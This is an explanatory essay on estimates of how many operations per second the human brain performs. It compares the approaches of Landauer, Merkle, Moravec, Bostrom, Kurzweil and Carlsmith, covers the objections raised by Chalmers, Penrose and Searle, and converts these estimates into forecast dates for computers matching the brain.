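A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second. If erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

The real number is probably far lower. The calculation assumes that the brain spends all its energy on erasing bits and does so as efficiently as physics allows. Most estimates of the brain's power are between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 40% of that goes on tasks other than signalling, but these corrections lower the ceiling only by a factor of about three. The assumption about efficiency matters much more. According to figures Carlsmith collected, one molecule of ATP, the fuel for cells, releases about 36 times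 the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A typical spike, the electrical pulse a neuron sends, uses more than ten billion times that minimum.

Even if we knew how many bits the brain erases, we couldn't work out from that how many operations it performs. An efficient digital circuit today erases about 500 bits when it multiplies two 8-bit numbers, so a computer built from such circuits, running on 20 watts at body temperature, could do only about 10¹⁹ multiplications a second. But an operation doesn't have to erase any bits. If a computer keeps the product and one of the two numbers it multiplied, it can usually work out the other, so it loses no information. In theory, a computer can do any calculation reversibly like this, with only modest extra time and memory. Landauer's principle would then set no limit on how many operations it could do on 20 watts.

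Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain the problem. Suppose every brick in a bridge needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of an old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If they built it of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If they built it of steel, you can infer very little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks would do the same job. Similarly, a limit on the brain's bit erasures limits the number of computer operations needed to match it only if the brain works somewhat like a computer that erases bits.

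There are decent reasons to think the brain performs a finite amount of computation. The physicist Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that perception has to throw information away, since trillions of photons reach the eye and the brain reduces them to an answer, such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or to the right. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, said that practical reversible hardware would make today's best devices look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. The brain is warm and noisy and has large components, so it is unlikely to contain such hardware. But the computer scientist Paul Christiano raised the possibility that if evolution had come across useful reversible mechanisms early on, brains might have relied on them from the start.

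Carlsmith concluded that there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He acknowledges that this conclusion depends on Landauer's principle together with judgements about what brain tissue can plausibly do, and on the belief that one floating-point operation is enough to replace each useful step the brain takes. The limit is still useful because it is based on the brain's energy use and doesn't require a detailed theory of how neurons compute. Working estimates of the brain's operations, including one that Ralph Merkle based on energy, are at least four orders of magnitude lower.

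### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, gave what is probably the most careful version of the premise. He writes "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person, and argues as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
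3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to be a machine, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour. The things that might prevent AI are disasters, a lack of interest, and deliberate efforts to stop it.

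This version avoids some of the trouble with "finite" because it doesn't require the brain to be a digital computer or to perform any particular number of operations. It also makes clear that success only requires reproducing behaviour approximately.

The second premise depends on how much computation is needed. Chalmers supports it by observing that a computer can simulate microscopic physics as closely as we like, and hence can simulate any machine. This seems right in principle, but simulating the brain at the level of atoms would again take 10⁴¹ updates a second. His argument that people will be able to do it "before long" relies on the steady growth of biological knowledge and of simulation, and he sees no sign that either is about to stop. Computing power alone would not be enough. A later model from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford also required a project with enough money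 to buy the computers, and a technology that could scan a human brain in enough detail.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries, which he describes as conservative compared with the decades that many singularity enthusiasts had in mind. So the best version of the premise makes human-level AI likely at some point, but gives almost no reason to expect it in 2020 rather than 2120.

### Penrose and quantum effects

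Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that a computer can't do everything the brain does because human thought involves something no computer can calculate. His argument builds on one that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961. Kurt Gödel had proved that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough to cover arithmetic, there is a true statement that nobody can prove using those rules. Lucas argued that a person can still see that the statement is true, so the person can't just be following the rules.

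The usual reply is that people can see the statement is true only if they know the rules are consistent. Nobody could check this for rules as complicated as the ones that might describe a whole brain. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so the rules that describe a mathematician may be inconsistent. Most people who have examined the argument think this reply succeeds.

Penrose also needed a physical process that could do what computers can't. He proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny hollow tubes that help cells keep their shape, and developed the idea with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. On their account, microtubules act as quantum computers, and an effect of gravity on quantum states produces consciousness. The proposal could undermine the forecasts in two ways. If the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, a conventional computer could still imitate it in principle, but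 might need vastly more operations than anyone had estimated. If the gravitational effect were non-computable, no conventional computer of any realistic size would be enough, however fast.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, examined whether quantum states could last long enough in the brain to be useful. A quantum computer needs superpositions, in which a particle is in some sense in two places at once. Almost any interaction with the surroundings that depends on the particle's position destroys the superposition, which is called decoherence. For a neuron to be both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would have to be on both sides of its membrane at once. Tegmark calculated that collisions with other ions and with water molecules would end this state in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For a microtubule he got about 10⁻¹³ seconds, even when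 he ignored collisions with nearby water.

Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so superpositions in microtubules would vanish more than ten billion times too quickly to play a part in them. Tegmark's figures are rough, but the margin is so large that the imprecision hardly matters. Even an imaginary neuron in which only one ion crossed the membrane would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

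Hameroff and his colleague Jack Tuszynski disputed the calculation, but *Quantum Models of Mind* reports that their criticism contains a mistake about the temperatures at which decoherence occurs. Other replies accepted Tegmark's numbers but questioned the conclusions drawn from them. Kurita, in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, agrees that neural networks can't be quantum computers, but argues that decoherence alone doesn't make a system classical. The physicist Henry Stapp answered Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). In Stapp's theory, thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects that survive decoherence, which he distinguishes from those a quantum computer uses.

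Bostrom had assumed that quantum effects could be ignored, and two years later Tegmark's calculation gave good grounds for that assumption, at least for quantum computing. The calculation doesn't address the argument from Gödel's theorem, but it removes the most concrete suggestion for how a brain could do something a computer can't.

Chalmers answers Penrose differently. He argues that even if the brain depends on non-computable quantum processes, it is still a physical mechanism, and people might build artificial systems that use the same processes. A singularity could then still happen, but its date couldn't be predicted from the growth of ordinary computers, because intelligence would require a device based on unknown physics.

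The same is true of what Chalmers considers the most important remaining objection, that something non-mechanical affects what the brain does. Its proponents usually think that the mind is partly non-physical and acts on the brain. Stapp's theory comes close to this view. Chalmers is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this one, and thinks that even if consciousness does affect behaviour, a machine could probably emulate its role. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled. If he is wrong, a perfect simulation of the brain's physics would behave differently from a person.

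### Searle and understanding

The philosopher John Searle made an objection that sounds equally serious but doesn't affect the forecasts. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules the man passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, even if the program simulates a brain in full detail, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

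Ned Block argued along similar lines in 1981, using a machine that looks up all its replies in an enormous table. In both cases the machine behaves exactly as one would expect an intelligent person to, and the question is whether it has a mind. The objection therefore doesn't count against a prediction about behaviour.

Many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion, often arguing that the whole system of man, book and room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Chalmers holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important aspects of a mind. But for the emulation argument he measures intelligence by behaviour. He writes that systems that produced apparently superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

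Vinge (1993) wrote that if either Penrose or Searle was right, there might never be a singularity, and people would notice hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because they couldn't automate the design of better hardware. This prediction would make sense if Penrose were right, but it is hard to see why it would follow from Searle's argument, which gives no reason to think that a program without understanding would be bad at engineering. Perhaps Vinge was thinking of his description of superhuman computers as "awake".

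Searle's argument matters much less for the forecasts than for someone who hopes to live on as a copy in a computer. The forecasts require only that a computer reproduce how a brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish such an emulation from a "mind emulation", which also produces conscious experience.

### Is "the brain computes" a metaphor?

Estimating how much computing power could do what the brain does doesn't require assuming that the brain works like a computer. Carlsmith's estimates assume that enough floating-point operations could accomplish the brain's tasks, but not that the brain does anything resembling a floating-point operation. Meteorologists likewise simulate the weather on computers without assuming that the atmosphere works like one. Some critics complain that calling the brain a computer is just a metaphor, like earlier comparisons of the brain to a clock or a telephone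 exchange. This is a reasonable complaint about how to describe the brain, which has no central clock and no program stored separately from the machinery that runs it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued in 1972 that people don't think by applying explicit rules to symbols, as the AI programs of the time did. Chalmers replies that a brain that doesn't work this way can still be a mechanism, perhaps one more like an artificial neural network, and that computers can simulate those too. If Dreyfus was right, the limits of rule-based programs could well have delayed human-level AI, but his argument didn't show that computers can't reproduce the brain's behaviour.

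The computer metaphor is misleading when people talk about "the" number of operations the brain performs, because the same task can take very different numbers of operations depending on how it is done. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head occupies a great many neurons, while a computer does it in a single operation. A forecast needs the number of operations sufficient to do what the brain does, which could be much smaller than the number needed to imitate how the brain does it.

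Anyone who wants to imitate the brain has to decide what to copy. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, people who believe the brain can be simulated need to say which physical properties of its basic working unit they can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that this question is crucial. They compare the problem with imitating an old computer on a new one. The programmer reproduces the contents of the memory and what the processor does to them, but ignores the electricity in the circuits. Engineers know which details of a computer they can ignore because other engineers designed it that way. Nobody designed the brain, and in 2002 neuroscientists could not say whether a neuron was more like a single switch or a small computer.

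## How many operations per second the brain was thought to perform

Estimates in the best-known forecasts around 2002 ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, a thousandfold difference. Nobody could measure the brain's computation directly, so forecasters estimated it from the number of connections in the brain, the computing needed to do the job of one small part, or the brain's energy use.

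### Counting synapses

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of signals each carries per second, and then by the number of operations a computer would need to handle one signal. Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals a second through every synapse, and 5 bits of information in each signal:

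10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second. Counting bits as operations is a shortcut, because bits measure how much information a signal carries, not how much work it takes to process. A computer might imitate a neuron's response to a five-bit signal with one addition, or it might need a hundred steps.

Kurzweil assumed the same number of neurons but only 1,000 connections for each, with 200 calculations a second in every connection:

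10¹¹ × 1,000 × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶

Kurzweil's total is about a twelfth of Bostrom's. He assumes a fifth as many connections and counts one operation per signal instead of five, which makes the total 25 times smaller, but he also assumes twice the signaling rate. Kurzweil called his figure "conservatively high", presumably because overestimating the brain's computing power makes a forecast too late rather than too early.

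The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had already published an estimate based on synapses in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), which appeared in the newsletter *Foresight Update*. He multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁶ operations a second. This is within a factor of two of Kurzweil's result, but only by coincidence, because Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses and a twentieth of the rate.

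The signal rate turned out to be the least accurate of these inputs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the evidence and settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 signal a second. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second at their fastest, but recordings from living brains usually find rates between 0.01 and 10. Even those may be too high, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. The strongest evidence is Lennie's 2003 calculation of how much firing the brain's energy supply can support. If every neuron fired 1.8 times a second, together they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 times a second they would use more than the whole body.

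Bostrom's rate of 100 per second therefore cannot be the average. Kurzweil's 200 seems to come from the five milliseconds a connection takes to reset, a figure he used in his 2005 book. The reset time gives only the maximum rate at which a connection could work.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Total ops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
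| Bostrom, 1997 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 0.1–1 | 1–100 | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |

If each synapse carries one signal a second, Bostrom's other assumptions give 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and Kurzweil's give 10¹⁴. Carlsmith's range still reaches 10¹⁷ because he allows up to 100 operations per signal. One operation is enough to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The rest allow for complications, such as the way a signal's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds.

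In a footnote, Bostrom considered a tenfold increase to allow for the precise timing of signals, but decided against most of it because he suspected his other values were already too high. He thought the true figure couldn't be much above 10¹⁷ operations per second and might be far below it.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec didn't count synapses. He asked how much computing does the same job as a piece of the brain, and chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did similar work. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needs around 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching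 the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. That makes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Scaling by size instead of by number of neurons made Moravec's estimate 100 times higher. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² ops. Bostrom describes the method as if Moravec had worked out the capacity of one neuron and multiplied it by the number in the brain, but the 10¹⁴ ops Bostrom quotes depends on volume.

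Merkle scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. He assumed that each of the retina's million output cells needs 100 additions, 100 times a second, and that the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. This gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, with Moravec's figure at the top of the range.

Another problem is that the retina does more than find edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Carlsmith estimated that artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But nobody has shown that the retina's work requires networks this large, and Carlsmith treated the result as weak evidence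 that his own range was too low.

The retina also learns less than most of the brain and has a narrower job. Bostrom argued that this shouldn't make the estimate too low. Evolution has had a long time to make edge detection efficient, so if anything he expected more waste in the parts of the brain that do abstract thinking. That is a reasonable guess, but he had no measurement of the waste in either place.

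Moravec checked his figure against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using specialized chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the "strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30, which would mean that Kasparov and Deep Blue applied about the same computing power to the game.

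Moravec gives no independent reason for the 1/30. If the efficiency were 1/3, the same match would imply a brain of 10¹³ ops, and if it were 1/3,000, a brain of 10¹⁶. Neither figure sounds absurd. A better chess program could also have played as well with fewer operations, which would have lowered the estimate even though Kasparov's brain was the same. So the match is compatible with Moravec's figure but hardly supports it.

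Moravec's other check used memory. Computers had long come with about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which at that ratio corresponds to 100 million MIPS. But the one byte is a guess. The ratio also depends on what a machine is for. Moravec notes that sound and video processors have many MIPS per megabyte, while slow security cameras have many megabytes per MIPS.

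### Dividing the brain's energy by the cost of a signal

Merkle's main argument was about how many signals the brain has enough power to send. He put its power consumption at 25 watts and rounded this down to 10 watts for useful computation. He then worked out the energy needed to move a signal one millimetre.

Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with a small gap about every millimetre, and the signal jumps from gap to gap. At each jump the fibre's membrane discharges and then has to recharge, like a capacitor in an electrical circuit. The energy stored in a capacitor is ½CV², where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Merkle estimated the capacitance of one gap and the insulated stretch next to it at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads. For the voltage he used 0.11 volts, which combines the electrical difference across the membrane with the push from the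 higher concentration of sodium outside. The energy per jump is then

½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

Ten watts is ten joules a second, enough for about 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps.

To turn jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses along a signal's path, which neuroscience textbooks didn't normally give. He estimated it from the time a person takes to recognize an image, which is about a tenth of a second. A synapse delays a signal by about a millisecond, so the signal can pass at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to about one synapse operation, and the brain performs at most 2 × 10¹⁵ of them a second. Merkle thought this upper bound was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

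This method has the advantage of not requiring the number of synapses or the firing rate, which people had guessed badly. Its ceiling is about three million times lower than the one from Landauer's principle because it uses the energy of a signal in a real nerve fibre instead of the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. The conversion to synapses is the least certain step. The signal could pass at most a hundred synapses, and if it passes only ten, the total falls to 2 × 10¹⁴. Like the synapse counts, the result doesn't establish how many computer operations a synapse operation is worth.

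Taking his energy, synapse and retina estimates together, Merkle concluded that the brain's raw computing power was between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second.

### Copying neurons or copying what they achieve

Merkle discussed his estimate in *Brain Computational Memory Limits* (Merkle, 1989), a message he sent to an online nanotechnology newsgroup in June 1989, before the article appeared. In it he quotes a reader, Thomas Donaldson, who thought he might find reasons to believe the figure was off by a factor of ten, but called that "trivia" and wanted to know what the number signified.

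Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates differ mostly over whether a program must simulate individual neurons. Divided among 10¹¹ neurons, Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations per second allow a million per neuron, and Moravec's 10¹⁴ allow a thousand. Moravec conceded that a thousand is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each neuron.

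Simulating a machine's parts can take far more computation than doing the same work directly. Carlsmith considers a graphics processor with 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and allowed one operation per transistor per cycle would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the chip performs only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The estimate is about 200,000 times too high because it counts the operations needed to simulate every transistor rather than just the chip's arithmetic.

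Neurons may allow similar savings, since so much of the brain's capacity is used for repetition. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper in which Wärnberg and Kumar say that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Describing the activity is easier than predicting it, so this doesn't show that computing ten variables could replace the network. Still, it makes Moravec's approach look more promising than it did in 1998.

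Simulating groups of neurons with fewer operations requires knowing what each group does. Bostrom thought neuroscientists might know enough by 2004 to 2008. He also noted that if people must first build a whole brain neuron by neuron to learn how to simplify the groups, the simplification will come too late to bring human-level AI any sooner. A forecast that starts from 10¹⁴ therefore needs more neuroscience, or cleverer programming, than one that starts from 10¹⁷.

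Neuroscience has not progressed as fast as Bostrom hoped. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But as of 2020, according to Carlsmith, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

### How complicated is one neuron?

Bostrom's upper figure is high enough only if one neuron needs no more than a million operations per second. Some researchers already doubted this at the 1992 Thinking Machines workshop, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". According to Vinge, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware parity was 10 to 40 years away, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected a gap of ten orders of magnitude,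 because a single neuron might compute far more than people generally believed.

Vinge doesn't say how fast those computers were, but Moravec puts the supercomputers of 1990 at about a billion calculations a second. At that speed, the optimists' view implies that the brain performs at most 10¹² operations a second, and the pessimists' view implies perhaps 10¹⁹. Two years of growth in computer speed would make both figures somewhat higher. The majority view is weak evidence for Moravec's estimate, since a workshop with that title was unlikely to attract people who thought the job was hopeless. But the pessimists had identified what is still one of the largest uncertainties.

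The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the model. Carlsmith gives figures for two models that neuroscientists often use. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified model takes 13 operations for each millisecond of activity, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electric currents that produce a spike, takes 120 operations for every tenth of a millisecond. This comes to a little over a million operations a second per neuron and about 10¹⁷ for the brain, almost exactly Bostrom's figure.

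In their basic form, both models treat the neuron as a single point. Real neurons receive most of their signals on dendrites, a tree of fine branches where signals can affect one another before they reach the cell body. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes, and in one set of recordings from living animals they did so five to ten times as often as the cell bodies.

In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues tried to find out how much computing this involves. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a very detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and found that they needed a network with seven layers. Carlsmith calculates that running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the effects of one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the model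 neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty came mainly from that receptor and not from the neuron's shape or its other electrical properties.

If the brain really needed 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, even the 1992 pessimists would have underestimated it. That figure is doubtful, partly because the network imitated a simulated neuron rather than a real one and had to predict individual spikes very precisely, which may be more than thinking requires. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves expected that a smaller network could do the same job. More fundamentally, predicting a system can take a lot of computation even if the system itself does little useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but can't be used as one.

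Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason why dendrites might add little computation. In a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 operations and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which adds up its share and makes a small decision before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of these decisions than there are inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

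This argument works well if the computer updates every input at every time step anyway, but less well for Carlsmith's own estimate, which counts operations for a synapse only when a signal arrives, about once a second or less. If the computer then had to update 100 branches every millisecond, the total could rise a hundredfold. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the biggest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires. Several of the experts he consulted expected models simpler than Hodgkin–Huxley to be good enough, while others were undecided or leaned towards higher figures.

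### Estimates since 2002

Carlsmith reports the figures that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study gave for simulating a brain at different levels of detail. A model that treats neurons in groups takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a network of individual spiking neurons about 10¹⁸. Tracking the chemistry inside the cells takes 10²⁵, and reproducing the random behaviour of single molecules takes 10⁴³. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, whose participants included Merkle, the consensus was that copying a brain would require a level of detail between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

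These numbers are far higher than those from 2002, but they are estimates for imitating the brain's workings, which the forecasts didn't require. The poll still weakens the case for expecting to reach human-level AI by copying a brain closely, which is one of the routes Kurzweil proposed.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked only how much computing power it would take to do the brain's intellectual work. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he concludes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would plausibly be enough, and that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. These figures are for running a machine that already has the brain's abilities. Training a machine to acquire them takes far more computation in total. He also stresses that he isn't a neuroscientist, that experts disagree, and that those who agreed to talk to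 him may have leaned towards low numbers.

Carlsmith also tried a modern version of Moravec's method, with the visual cortex in place of the retina. The neural network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ operations to sort an image into one of 1,000 categories, roughly as accurately as a person on a standard test. A person can recognize about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then assumed that this kind of sorting uses 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that truly human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions moved the answer as low as 10¹³ or as high as 3 × 10¹⁷, and he described some of the inputs as "very made-up".

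Another approach compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated how often signals pass between neurons and multiplied by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in eight leading supercomputers, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano made a similar comparison with a single graphics processor and got 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, which is lower by at least a factor of 100.

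Jacob Cannell has also favoured the low end. Defending his essay *Brain efficiency* on the forum LessWrong, he argued that 1,000 graphics processors were already roughly powerful enough to run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized neural network, if people knew the right algorithms. That would be about one processor per brain, and the processor in Carlsmith's comparison does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But Cannell's copies share a single network, so one copy running alone might need more hardware.

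Moravec's 10¹⁴, Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ and Bostrom's rounded 10¹⁷ all fall within Carlsmith's range, even though the older estimates based on synapse counts assumed firing rates at least ten times too high, and in Bostrom's and Kurzweil's cases at least a hundred times. Those estimates stay within the range partly because Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal, where they used one or five. His range is also wider than the 2002 range, spanning a factor of 10,000 instead of 1,000. After two decades of research, neuroscientists had good reasons to reject a firing rate of 100 per second, but they hadn't settled whether a machine needs to copy each neuron or only reproduce what groups of neurons do.

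## From an operation count to a year

Turning the brain's operations per second into a date takes three more numbers: a starting year, the speed of a computer in that year, and the doubling time. The formula is

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(operations needed ÷ operations available)

where log₂ means the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to a given number. If the brain does eight times as many operations per second as the best computer of 2000, the gap is three doublings. With a doubling time of two years, hardware parity comes in 2006.

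A thousandfold increase takes almost exactly ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. So if the brain needs 1,000 times as many operations as a forecaster assumed, parity comes 10 years later with a doubling time of 12 months, 15 years later with 18 months and 20 years later with 24. The low and high estimates for the brain, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ ops, also differ by a factor of a thousand.

Kurzweil relied on this in *Information Technology Symposium* (Rothstein, Kurzweil and Weisberg, 2000). Edward Rothstein had suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would mean a delay of 9 years, by a million 17, and by a billion 26. With steady yearly doubling, the delays would be 10, 20 and 30 years. His figures are lower because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

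The arithmetic is fine, but it gives a date for almost any operation count. Simulating a brain atom by atom would take 10⁴¹ updates a second, 96 doublings beyond the fastest computer of 1997. With yearly doubling, computers would reach that speed in about 2094, a date that is hard to take seriously. An error in the brain estimate delays the date by only a decade or two if the growth lasts that much longer, which the formula assumes.

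### Bostrom's dates for a supercomputer

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² ops. Reaching 10¹⁴ ops requires a 67-fold increase, or 6.06 doublings. That takes six years if speed doubles every 12 months, or nine years if it doubles every 18 months, which gives the start of 2004 or the start of 2007. Bostrom's range was 2004 to 2008, so its later end is about a year too late.

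Reaching 10¹⁷ takes 16.02 doublings, which gives the start of 2014 or 2022, but Bostrom wrote 2015 and 2024. He may have used his brain estimate before rounding it down, since 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops gives almost exactly those two years. The discrepancy is much smaller than the range. He noted that a tenfold higher estimate would add only three to five years, which is correct, since tenfold is 3.3 doublings.

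The speed of the fastest supercomputer depends on how much its owner will spend as well as on the price of computing. Bostrom mentions a machine twice as fast, which the US government had ordered for $94 million for work on its nuclear weapons. Doubling the spending at most doubles the speed, so it brings parity forward by at most 12 to 18 months. Bostrom concludes that even massive extra funding would make little difference in the short term.

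Bostrom also left a cheaper source of computing power out of his dates. One project hoped to collect 10¹³ ops over the internet by having 100,000 volunteers install a screen saver that did calculations for a central computer. Starting from that figure would have made all his dates three or four years earlier. He thought brain simulations might be easy to divide among many computers in this way, but he treated the possibility only as an additional reason to expect growth to continue.

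In a postscript of August 2000, he wrote that hardware seemed to be moving somewhat faster than expected. IBM planned to have Blue Gene ready around 2005, with more than 10¹⁵ ops. Doubling every year from 1997 would give less than half of that by the end of 2005. Blue Gene would get its speed from a very large number of parallel processors rather than from dramatically faster ones. This gave him another reason to track computing power per dollar.

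### Twelve dates from one formula

The dates in the following table come from the formula, not from any forecaster. They use the two brain estimates, the three doubling times that people cited in the late 1990s, and two machines. The machines are Bostrom's supercomputer and a personal computer running at 100 MIPS, or 10⁸ ops, a speed Moravec thought ordinary machines had passed by 1997.

| Machine in December 1997 | Ops needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
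|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, 1.5 × 10¹² ops | 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| Supercomputer, 1.5 × 10¹² ops | 10¹⁷ | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| Personal computer, 10⁸ ops | 10¹⁴ | 2018 | 2028 | 2038 |
| Personal computer, 10⁸ ops | 10¹⁷ | 2028 | 2043 | 2058 |

Seven of the twelve dates fall between 2010 and 2030, two are earlier, and three are later. The earliest and latest are 54 years apart, although people at the time seriously defended every input.

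The choice of machine matters more than the choice of brain estimate. With doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months, switching from the supercomputer to the personal computer adds 14, 21 and 28 years, while switching from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ adds 10, 15 and 20. The doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so going from 12 months to 24 adds six years in the top row and thirty in the bottom one.

Landauer's principle limits a 20-watt brain to about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. If one erasure counts as one operation, the same calculation shows the supercomputer line reaching this limit in about 2030, 2046 or 2062. Someone who distrusted every estimate based on neurons, but accepted this limit and the growth trend, would still have expected a supercomputer to match the brain by the 2060s.

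### What the machine has to cost

Moravec dated parity to when a cheap computer would match the brain, because he thought human-like computers would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". Until then, he expected owners of the largest computers to use them for physical simulations that cheaper machines couldn't do, and AI researchers would have to wait. His date for the cheap machine, the 2020s, implies that computing power would double every 13 to 19 months, starting from 100 MIPS.

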